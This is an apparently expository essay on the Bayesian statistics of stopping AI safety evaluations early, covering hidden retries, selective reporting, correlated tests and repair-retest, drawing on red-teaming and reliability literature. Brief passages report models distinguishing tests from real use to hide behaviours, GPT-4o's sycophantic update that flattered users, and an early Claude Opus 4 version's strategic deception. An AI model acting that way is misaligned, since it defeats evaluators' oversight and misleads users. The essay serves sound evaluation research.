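Liu and colleagues argue that a wrong prior is the main danger in stopping early. If so, this kind of check is closer to what an analyst needs than AIPD is. It is best at detecting priors that are too narrow. A very wide prior makes almost any result unsurprising, so a single trial will rarely conflict with it. With the prior standard deviation of 1.67, an average of 1.00 easily passes the check even if real effects have a standard deviation of 0.3.

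## When the good result is that nothing failed

Caruso and colleagues illustrate AIPD with trials that measure an average response, which can fall at any distance from a boundary. The evaluator in the running example instead counts failures, and she stops at test 100 only if she has found none. Caruso and colleagues do not work through a case like hers, so the calculations below apply their formulas to it, using exact binomial probabilities.

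### The stop and the data are the same event

The adjusted posterior divides the likelihood of the data by the design likelihood, which is the probability that a model with failure rate θ would have led to the same decision. The evaluator stops at test 100 exactly when all 100 tests pass, so the design likelihood is (1 − θ)^100. The likelihood of her data is also (1 − θ)^100, so dividing one by the other gives 1 for every θ.

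If we condition on the evaluation having stopped, a clean run is certain whatever the failure rate, so it is not evidence for one rate over another. The adjusted posterior therefore equals the prior.

| | Before testing | After 100 clean tests, unadjusted | After 100 clean tests, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version (a), uniform prior: mean failure rate | 50% | 0.98% | 50% |
| Version (a), uniform prior: 95% upper limit | 95% | 2.9% | 95% |
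| Version (b), two kinds of model: probability of "risky" | 50% | 27% | 50% |

Under the adjusted analysis in version (a), a failure rate of 50% is still no less plausible than one of 0.1%, even though a model that failed half its tests would have less than one chance in 10^30 of passing 100 in a row. Even if her rule had been to stop after 10,000 clean tests, the adjusted upper limit would still be 95%.

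The colleague who planned exactly 100 tests did not have to decide when to stop, so his design likelihood is 1 and the adjustment does not change his estimate. With identical results, he would report an upper limit of 2.9% and she would report 95%. She ran the 100 tests once. Her figure would be right if she had rerun them until none failed and hidden the earlier attempts.

The result is little better under a more cautious stopping rule. Suppose she had planned 100 tests but would have stopped at the first failure. She then makes 99 decisions to continue, each because every test so far has passed, so the design likelihood is (1 − θ)^99. Stopping at the planned end adds no factor, so the adjusted analysis keeps only the evidence from the last test. With the uniform prior, its upper limit is 78%.

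Using only the last part of the data is a known option in adaptive experiments. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) shows that analysts who know how the experiment adapted can often do better than this by conditioning on less information. That doesn't help here, because the adjusted posterior already conditions only on her decisions, and those decisions reveal every result but the last.

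Marschner proposes comparing the evidence in the design with the evidence in the remaining data, and considers conditional inference more appropriate when the two conflict. This comparison also can't be made after a clean run that triggered the stop, because the remaining data contain no evidence about θ.

### AIPD rises with the evidence

AIPD is the logarithm of the average of 1 ÷ P(d | θ), minus the average of the logarithm of 1 ÷ P(d | θ). Both averages are over the unadjusted posterior, which has density (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n after n clean tests. AIPD has a simple formula in version (a).

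- To get the first average, we multiply this density by 1 ÷ (1 − θ)^n, which leaves the constant n + 1. The average is n + 1, and its logarithm is ln(n + 1).
- For the second, the logarithm of 1 ÷ (1 − θ)^n is −n × ln(1 − θ). The average of −ln(1 − θ) over the posterior is 1/(n + 1), so the term is n/(n + 1).

The difference is

AIPD = ln(n + 1) − n/(n + 1)

| Clean tests | Unadjusted 95% upper limit | AIPD (nats) |
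|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 3.63 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 4.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.91 |

The 3.63 nats for 100 tests equals the divergence calculated at the start between the posterior and the uniform prior, because the adjusted posterior is now the prior. Here AIPD measures how much the evaluator learned from her tests. In version (b), AIPD is 0.11 nats after 100 clean tests and 0.50 after 300, and it approaches ln 2, or 0.69, as the tests rule out "risky".

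In the three-stage trial, AIPD fell as the average response rose further above the boundary. But a clean run always lands exactly on its boundary, because the evaluator stops if there are zero failures and there can't be fewer than zero. Adding tests makes the boundary harder to reach but doesn't let a clean run go past it.

Caruso and colleagues prefer smaller values of AIPD. By that standard, ten clean tests would be better than 1,000, and one clean test, with an AIPD of 0.19, would be better than ten.

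The Bayes factor B is misleading here too. After 100 clean tests with a uniform prior, it favours the conditional model by 101 to 1, but only because that model takes the clean run as given instead of predicting it.

The approximation based on the variance of 1 ÷ P(d | θ) fails in version (a), as it did for the efficacy stop in the trial. The variance is infinite for any number of clean tests, because 1 ÷ (1 − θ)^n grows too quickly as θ approaches 100%. In version (b), which has only two failure rates, the approximation gives 0.134 nats after 100 tests, while the exact value is 0.110.

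### If the rule tolerates a failure, or the model has one

A less strict rule leaves the adjusted analysis with some evidence, though not much. Suppose the evaluator would have stopped at test 100 with at most one failure, and again saw none. In version (b), this rule gave an adjusted probability of 33% for "risky", not far from the unadjusted 27%. The uniform prior gives a much larger gap. The probability of a clean run, given that she stopped, is

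(1 − θ)^100 ÷ [(1 − θ)^100 + 100θ(1 − θ)^99] = (1 − θ) ÷ (1 + 99θ)

This probability falls slowly as the failure rate θ rises, from 50% at θ = 1% to 1% at θ = 50%. The adjusted 95% upper limit is therefore about 51%, compared with 2.9% unadjusted. The only remaining evidence is that she saw no failures when she might have seen one. If her rule had tolerated three failures, the same clean run would have been further from the boundary, and the adjusted limit would have been about 5%.

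The adjustment can also make a model that failed look safer than one that didn't. Suppose the evaluator stops after 100 tests if the model passes them all, and otherwise runs 100 more. One model fails once in the first 100 tests and not at all in the next 100. The design likelihood is now the probability of at least one failure in the first 100, or 1 − (1 − θ)^100. With the uniform prior, the posterior means are as follows.

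| Record | Unadjusted mean failure rate | Adjusted mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, no failures | 0.98% | 50% |
| 200 tests, one failure in the first 100 | 0.99% | 0.62% |

The unadjusted analysis rates the two models about equally, because a clean second batch roughly makes up for one failure in the first. The adjusted analysis rates the model with a failure about 80 times safer than the clean one. The formula discards the evidence about whether anything failed, which favored the clean model. For the model with a failure, it keeps the more reassuring facts that there was only one failure in the first batch and none in the second. That model's adjusted posterior is highest at a failure rate of zero, even though the observed failure rules that value out.

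When tests are independent, the timing of failures does not affect the ordinary posterior, and each failure raises the number of tests needed to reach a given confidence. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how many tests would be enough for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Starting from a uniform prior, a 99% probability that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 requires 4,602 tests with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two.

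The problem arises because only one possible record satisfies the stopping rule. If failures were common and the evaluator stopped when their share fell below, say, 30%, many records would satisfy the rule and the adjustment would behave much as it does in a trial. Caruso and colleagues illustrated their method on normally distributed responses and recommended "more appropriate families of distributions" for smaller samples. The binomial is the appropriate family for counting failures in independent tests, and the problem remains even though the calculations above use it without approximation. It also remains with a larger sample, since 10,000 clean tests give the same adjusted posterior as 100.

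### How much a clean run should change the estimate

The adjusted analysis gives the evaluator's clean run no weight, while the unadjusted analysis gives it the weight of 100 independent tests. That may be too much, and even 100 independent tests can provide little evidence about rare failures.

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strong the evidence from a clean run is. The ratio is the probability of a clean run at an elevated failure rate divided by its probability at an acceptable rate half as high. A ratio of 1 would mean the clean run was no evidence either way.

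AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05% is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate only from 50% to 44%.

Kaur also calculates the probability that a model with a given failure rate still produces a clean run, and calls this false certification. A model that fails on 0.1% of tests would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time. If the failure rate were 1%, it would pass AdvBench only 0.5% of the time. These calculations assume a known failure rate, so one still needs a prior to get the probability that a model with a clean run is unsafe.

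The table gives the number of independent clean tests that Kaur's formulas require. "Odds" are the odds of the elevated rate against a rate half as high.

| What the clean run should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
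| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The evaluator's 100 tests are too few for any of these, even at a failure rate of 1%. Her tests were more informative in version (b) because its safe models fail 100 times less often than its risky ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. If the safe models had a failure rate of 0.5%, 100 tests without a failure would lower the probability of "risky" from 50% to 38%, compared with 27% in version (b).

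How far the odds that a model is unsafe should fall before approval depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds start even, the regulator should approve the model only once they fall to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1% and over 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 tests. Below a failure rate of about one in 70,000, even that many clean tests would not halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence.

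Clean runs are still informative. On AdvBench's 520 tests, a clean run favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours 0.5%, by about 7 to 1, because even at that rate we would expect two or three failures. Under the ordinary likelihood, one failure can therefore be evidence for the lower rate, but if the tests are independent, no failures in the same number of tests is always stronger evidence for it.

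### What counts as one test

All these figures assume independent tests, but a long list of prompts may contain far fewer independent tests than prompts. Benchmarks often include many prompts that share a template or paraphrase each other. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so the later passes add little evidence.

If prompts come in families of m and outcomes within a family have correlation ρ, Kaur divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a standard correction from survey sampling. For families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the evaluator's 100 tests would count as about 29. The upper limit from the rule of three would then be about 10% instead of 3%.

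Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for a run with no failures, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For four families of 25 tests with the same correlation, that model gives an upper limit of about 6%. The simple correction gives too high a limit in this case, but the beta-binomial limit is still twice the limit for independent tests.

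Similarly, a prompt that produces no failure in a few responses may produce one in a longer run. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* includes a larger experiment than the one described earlier, with 5,694 prompts from the AIRBENCH benchmark. For a Qwen model, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in five responses, but 790 of these (16%) produced at least one in a run of 150. For a Gemma model, 214 of 5,610 such prompts (3.8%) did.

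Raising the number of responses per prompt from five to 150 doubled the number of prompts known to cause failures in the Qwen model, from 771 to 1,554. But the share of its responses that were unsafe hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate how often the model fails across this set of prompts, but far too few to identify which prompts can make it fail.

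A published result can be unclear about which of these rates it describes. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would want to know because they receive individual responses.

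The difference is greatest in adaptive red-teaming, where an expert or an automated attacker chooses each prompt in light of the model's earlier replies. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then the independent unit, so an expert who sends 100 prompts this way has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. If the evaluator's 100 tests had been one such campaign, her uniform prior would apply to the campaign success rate, and the 95% upper limit on that rate after one unsuccessful campaign would be 78%.

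One campaign can still be strong evidence if it discriminates well between safe and unsafe models. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign elicits harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. When a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀). Kaur gives these illustrative values:

| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio after one campaign that finds nothing | Probability of "unsafe", starting from 50% |
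|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

The campaign in the first row provides as much evidence for distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would. The campaign in the last row provides none, although it breaks unsafe models just as often. Evaluators often report an attack's success rate, but that figure alone doesn't show how reassuring a failed attack is.

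### If the evaluator is not sure the tests are independent

An evaluator rarely knows how strongly her tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for this uncertainty with a model that has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if the two are equal, and failures and successes cluster if the second is higher. At the extreme, the first result determines all the others, so a software system with failure rate θ has no failures in a run of any length with probability 1 − θ.

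To see the effect of such doubt, suppose that in version (b) the evaluator instead thinks there is a 10% chance that her tests are all alike in this extreme sense, whichever kind of model she has, and a 90% chance that they are independent.

| Clean tests | Probability of "risky" if the tests are certainly independent | Probability of "risky" with a 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 30% |
| 300 | 4.8% | 13% |
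| 1,000 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 19% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 50% |

The doubt makes little difference after 100 tests. After 1,000, it keeps the probability of "risky" from falling much below 10%, and more clean tests then start to raise that probability. Even a safe model, with a failure rate of 0.01%, should fail about ten times in 100,000 independent tests. If it never fails, the most likely explanation is that the tests are all alike and so amount to a single test.

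Salako and Zhao find the same rise and fall in confidence with a more cautious method. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as a 5% chance that the outcomes are positively correlated, instead of a complete prior over the two unknowns. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system. If the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation, this worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test more likely to pass, hardly matters, because a long clean run is strong evidence against it.

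A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) gives an example with 100,000 tests and no failures. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 0.0047%. If the assessor gives a prior probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation between tests, the worst-case bound is 10%, over 2,000 times higher. Because these are worst cases, they show how little the evidence guarantees, not the failure rate the assessor should expect.

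Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao consider fault-free software plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for autonomous vehicles, which rely on machine learning. It seems no more plausible for a large language model.

In some of their scenarios, a few failures give more confidence than none. This resembles the reversal in the adjusted analysis, but here the reason is sound, because tests that give different results cannot all be alike. In the example with a 10% doubt, one failure in 10,000 tests would lower the probability of "risky" from 19% to practically zero. The failure shows that the tests can detect one, so the 9,999 passes count as separate evidence. After only 100 tests, one failure would instead raise the probability of "risky"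 to 97%.

Salako and Zhao suggest two practical reasons why an unreliable system might keep passing. The tests may be unusually easy, or the grading procedure may miss failures. An automated grader that misses a certain kind of harmful answer will miss it in every test, so running more tests with the same grader won't reveal the problem.

### Checking that the tests can detect a failure

An evaluator can rule out these explanations by running the same tests on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur calls this a positive control and considers it necessary for interpreting any campaign that finds nothing, because it lets the evaluator measure q₁. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models for this purpose but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

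The control needs enough runs to estimate q₁ well. If ten independent campaigns against the unsafe model all succeed, the 95% lower limit on q₁ is 74%. With a q₀ of 10%, finding nothing in the new model is then only sure to favour safety by about 3.5 to 1. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur recommends using an upper limit for q₀, which understates the evidence for safety if that limit is too high.

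A positive control cannot show that the new model behaves normally during testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If the new model hides a behaviour when it detects a test, and the control model does not, the q₁ measured on the control is too high for the new model. The new model's clean run is then weaker evidence than the formula implies.

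A clean run also gives no evidence about situations unlike those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But the evaluator's upper limit of 2.9% applies only to the distribution she drew her tests from, and extending it to real use requires a separate argument.

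Readers can rarely check these points from what developers publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents described how the tests were correlated. Kaur proposes a reporting template that would include both, along with the unit of testing, q₁ and q₀. The template has no entry for the stopping rule, although its confidence limit assumes the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance.

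## Retries, repairs and private knowledge

Kaur's template also has no entry for earlier runs the evaluator left out, private doubts that affected her decision to stop, or repairs made after a failure. Under all three positions on early stopping, these can make a clean run misleading. Berry and Harrell's proof applies only if the reported data include everything that influenced the stop. The adjustment Caruso and colleagues recommend is designed to correct for selection. The matching prior Liu and colleagues ask for doesn't protect a reader who sees only part of the record.

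### Hidden retries

Suppose the evaluator runs up to ten batches of 100 tests on a model, stops at the first batch without a failure, and reports only that batch. In version (b), a risky model fails 1% of tests and passes a batch with probability 36.6%. The chance that all ten batches contain a failure is 0.634^10, or about 1%, so about 99% of risky models end up with a clean report, as do practically all safe models.

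Out of 1,000 risky and 1,000 safe models, about 990 and 1,000 therefore get a clean report, and the right posterior for "risky" is 49.7%. A reader who takes the batch for the whole evaluation will calculate 27%. The KL divergence from the reader's posterior to the right one is

0.27 × ln(0.27 ÷ 0.497) + 0.73 × ln(0.73 ÷ 0.503) = −0.165 + 0.273 = 0.108 nats

Most of the damage comes from the first few retries.

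| Tries allowed | Risky models that get a clean report | Right probability of "risky" | Divergence from the reader's 27% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 37% | 0.024 |
| 3 | 75% | 43% | 0.053 |
| 5 | 90% | 47% | 0.087 |
| 10 | 99% | 49.7% | 0.108 |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 0.110 |

Retrying also takes few tests. With no limit on tries, a risky model needs 2.7 batches on average, or about 273 tests, to produce a clean batch. That is fewer than the 300 tests the evaluator had planned. A model with a failure rate of 5% would need about 17,000. Hidden retries are therefore most useful for clearing models that are only moderately bad.

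Longer batches only partly offset the effect of hidden retries. After a single clean run of 300 tests, the probability of "risky" is 4.8%. If the evaluator allowed herself ten hidden tries at 300 tests, the correct probability would be 28%, about the same as after a single clean run of 100 tests.

Disclosing the retries would greatly change the estimate. Suppose the report said that the first batch contained at least one failure and the second contained none. A risky model produces that sequence 23% of the time and a safe one only 1% of the time, so the probability of "risky" would be 96%. A reader who knows only that ten tries were allowed gets 49.7%, because the model may have passed at the first try, as nearly all the safe models and more than a third of the risky ones do.

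*Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data* (1977) is an early treatment of this kind of problem. The general remedy is to include the reporting process in the likelihood, which a reader can do without knowing what the evaluator did. For example, a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator allowed herself ten tries, and an 80% chance that she ran one batch, should put the probability of "risky" at 33%.

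### AIPD as a limit on what retries can cost

A model with failure rate θ passes one batch with probability q = (1 − θ)^100. The chance of at least one clean batch in r tries is 1 − (1 − q)^r, which approaches 1 as r grows for every failure rate below 100%. In that limit, a clean report provides no evidence about θ, so the correct posterior is the prior.

For a clean run, the adjusted analysis also gives the prior, so as the number of allowed retries grows, the right posterior moves from the unadjusted posterior towards the adjusted one and never passes it. AIPD, the divergence between the unadjusted and adjusted posteriors, can be read as the largest error that hidden retries could cause for a reader who took the report at face value. In version (b) that maximum is 0.110 nats, and ten tries are enough to produce an error of 0.108.

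This reading fits one of the reasons Caruso and colleagues give for adjusting, though they do not offer the reading themselves. They say the design likelihood reflects the fact that only data leading to the observed decisions could have been observed. That is true for a reader who would never have seen a batch with a failure, but not for one whose evaluator would have continued to 300 tests and reported the result.

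AIPD can be a very loose limit. In version (a), with the uniform prior, it is 3.63 nats after 100 clean tests. Ten hidden tries would account for only about 0.23 nats of this, raising the mean failure rate from 0.98% to 1.7% and the 95% upper limit from 2.9% to 4.1%. Reaching the full 3.63 nats would take about 10^30 tries, enough for even a model that fails half its tests to produce a clean batch. Version (b) nearly reaches the limit only because its risky models pass so easily.

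### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers rarely retest exactly the same model. More often they test several versions and publish the result for the best one. Whether this counts as a hidden retry depends on how much the versions have in common.

Suppose a developer tests up to ten versions of a model, with 100 tests each, and releases the first with a clean run. If the versions are independent and each is as likely to be risky as safe, the probability that the released one is risky is the usual 27%. The selection doesn't distort this figure, because rejecting a version also discards its failure rate. If all the versions share one failure rate, testing ten of them is the same as testing one model ten times, and the probability is 49.7%. Real versions fall somewhere between these two cases, like the drugs from one chemical class that Senn considered, where results for the other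 drugs were also informative about the drug selected.

The best documented case in AI concerns capability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

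Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much a retry could help when the model itself doesn't change. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap is ordinary noise, and a company that could keep the higher score would benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap reflects both luck and any real difference in quality, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

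Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. Their evidence on the main point still seems strong, because the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's account of a rival's motives.

The paper recommends that the leaderboard permanently publish every submitted score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. For a safety evaluation, publishing every score would matter much more, because readers could then use the full record. With only a limit of three tries, the right probability of "risky" would still be 43% if the three versions were effectively the same model.

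There seems to be no documented case of a developer secretly rerunning a safety evaluation until it produced a good result. This is only weak reassurance, because an undisclosed rerun leaves no public trace.

### Stopping because of something the report leaves out

An evaluator can also mislead with a single run if she bases her decision to stop on knowledge she doesn't report. Suppose she has seen how the model behaved during training. If she doubts the model, she tends to stop after 100 clean tests, because more tests might turn up a failure. If she trusts it, she usually goes on to 300 to get a stronger result. Her judgment is imperfect, so over many models she stops after 100 clean tests with probability 0.9 if the model is risky and 0.3 if it is safe.

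| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clean after 100 tests | 366 | 990 |
| Clean, and she stops | 329 | 297 |
| Clean, and she continues | 37 | 693 |

Of the 626 models on which she stops, 52.6% are risky, compared with only 5% of those she continues to test. A reader who knows the results but not her habits will again calculate 27%, and the KL divergence from that to the correct 52.6% is 0.135 nats. A reader who also knows her habits should be slightly more worried after this clean report than before the tests.

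This stopping rule is informative in Berger and Wolpert's strict sense, because the recorded data don't include her doubts. The two stopping probabilities affect the 52.6% only through their ratio. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 would give the same result, because a stop would still be three times as likely for a risky model.

The adjusted analysis gives 50% here, which is also too optimistic, because it removes all the evidence that the stop provides about the model, including the evidence in the evaluator's doubts. For the same reason, AIPD doesn't limit the error that private knowledge can cause. If she were 30 times as likely to stop on a risky model as on a safe one, the right probability would be 92% and the divergence from 27% would be 1.26 nats.

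Private knowledge can also make the reader's estimate too pessimistic. An evaluator might stop early on models she has good reason to trust and keep testing the ones she doubts. If she stops on 30% of risky models and 90% of safe ones, the reverse of the earlier probabilities, only 11% of the models she stops on are risky. The reader's estimate is still 27%, and the divergence is 0.098 nats.

The cases in this section can be set beside the evaluator who ran 100 tests once and reported them all.

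| How the clean report came about | Right probability of "risky" | Divergence from 27% to the right posterior (nats) | AIPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, fully reported | 27% | 0 | 0.110 |
| Up to ten tries, only the clean one reported | 49.7% | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| One run, stopped because of private doubts | 52.6% | 0.135 | 0.110 |
| One run, stopped because of private confidence | 11% | 0.098 | 0.110 |

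AIPD is the same in every row, as it was for the three-stage trial. The divergences in the third column differ, but calculating them requires knowing how the report came about, and anyone who knows that can calculate the correct posterior directly.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had tested well but had raised private doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

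The doubts in this case did not lead anyone to cut the testing short, so the decision to stop was not misleading. But an outsider who saw only the formal results would have missed evidence that the company had. If testers feel this kind of unease three times as often about risky models as about safe ones, learning of it would raise the probability of "risky" in version (b) from 27% to 52.6%, as the evaluator's private doubts did. More runs of the existing tests would not have helped, because OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals like the testers' unease, even when the measured results look good.

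Berger and Wolpert proposed recording whatever influenced the decision to stop. An evaluator would therefore report her doubts along with the test results. Doubts are harder to turn into a likelihood than the arrival times in Berger and Wolpert's example, but a reader who knows about them can at least ask how often the evaluator's doubts have proved correct before.

### Test, repair, retest

When a test reveals a failure, developers usually try to repair the system and test it again. Even if they disclose all of this, people can easily give the second test too much weight.

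Littlewood and Wright encountered the problem with the reactor software described earlier. Each test was a simulated demand, a set of sensor readings that should make the software shut the reactor down. The target was a failure rate below one in 1,000. Showing this with 99% probability took 4,602 demands without a failure. If a demand failed, the regulator would require the developers to find and remove the fault before any further test.

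One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require the same test again, ignoring both the failure and the demands the software had handled correctly before it. Supporters thought this was conservative because it gave the software no credit for those successes. But an early failure is stronger evidence against the software than the successes before it are in its favor.

Littlewood and Wright's alternative uses the whole test record, so with one failure the software needs 6,635 demands in total. If the failure came at demand 1,000, the software must handle another 5,635 without failing. If the regulator required only 4,602 more, the final probability that the software meets the target would be 97.6% instead of 99%, assuming the repair made no difference.

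The break-even point is a failure at demand 2,033, which leaves exactly 4,602 to go. Restarting the same test is too lenient if the failure comes earlier and stricter than necessary if it comes later. (For a failure at demand 1,200, the paper gives the remaining number as 5,335, but subtracting 1,200 from 6,635 gives 5,435.)

With a uniform prior, the evaluator in the running example needs 298 clean tests for a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, or 472 tests in total if one of them fails. If the model failed on test 50 and she kept the earlier results, she would need 422 more clean tests after the repair, compared with 298 if she started over. Her break-even point is a failure on test 174, when both options require 298 more clean tests.

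Littlewood and Wright also show that the answer depends on how the requirement is worded. A 99% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, possibly much higher. They prefer to require a high probability that the software will have no failures in a given number of future demands. The second column of figures below is based on a requirement of about a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands, which 4,602 demands without a failure also satisfy.

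| First failure at demand | Further clean demands to show a failure rate below 0.001 | Further clean demands to predict 46 without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the second requirement, the test after a failure is always longer than the first test. The chance of a failure in the next 46 demands is roughly 46 times the posterior mean failure rate. With a uniform prior, one failure in n demands doubles that mean from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2), so it takes about twice as many demands in total to bring the mean back down. The 99% upper limit rises by only 44%, so the first requirement is easier to meet again.

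They also warn about the order of the demands. The testers found it convenient to run the reactor's demands in batches, one type of emergency at a time. A test run this way can't end at the first failure or after a good start, because the early demands are not a random sample of the whole set. The same applies to an evaluator who runs a benchmark category by category. If the first 100 prompts all concern one kind of harm, getting through them without a failure gives little evidence about the other kinds.

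### How much credit a repair deserves

Littlewood and Wright give the repair no credit. They argue that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate, and that software faults can differ in their contributions by several orders of magnitude, so removing one might make almost no difference.

In version (b), much depends on the repair. Suppose a model fails its first test, which raises the probability that it is risky from 50% to 99%. The developer then attempts a repair that either makes the model safe or changes nothing, and the repaired model passes 100 tests.

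| Chance that the repair works | Probability of "risky" before the retest | Probability of "risky" after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 97% |
| 20% | 79% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% |

A developer who returns to the original 50% prior after a repair is in effect assuming that the repair had an even chance of working. That may be reasonable, but it needs evidence about how often similar repairs work.

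The table also leaves out the worst possibility, that the repair adds a new fault. Littlewood and Wright admit that their own rule has this weakness, because it assumes that the true failure rate stays the same, while a bad repair could raise it without limit. They thought a realistic model of repairs would be hard to build and left it for later.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, studied this question for self-driving cars. They assume an assessor who is 90% confident from the start that a car causes 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The car must then drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The developer then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version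 needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if 80% sure, about 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the original version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first assessment relied on a strong belief about the original version itself, whereas for the new version the assessor has only a belief about how it compares with the old one. Their method also assumes the worst case that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. It assigns any doubt about the update to the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is only just too dangerous. More clean miles by the old version cannot reduce that doubt, and beyond a certain point they increase it.

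Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that even an assessor who is certain the new software is better will be too optimistic after testing if they use the old software's distribution as the prior. For example, suppose the old model had a failure rate of either 10% or 0.01%, with equal probability. A repair reduces the 10% to 1% and leaves the 0.01% alone, so it can only help. With the old distribution as the prior, 100 clean tests practically rule out the bad case and give a mean failure rate of 0.01%. But the repaired model's bad case is now 1%, which is harder to detect. It passes 100 tests more than a third of the time, so the correct mean is 0.28%.

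In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a worst case, the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with an assessor's partial beliefs. Littlewood and Wright recommended this kind of prediction.

### Two repairs to AI systems

Anthropic repaired Claude Opus 4 after an early version failed a safety test, then released the model in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the outside group Apollo Research tested the early version and advised against releasing it because it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model the group had studied. The system card, as quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, attributes these findings largely, though not entirely, to a tendency to obey harmful instructions, which Anthropic had not yet corrected in that version.

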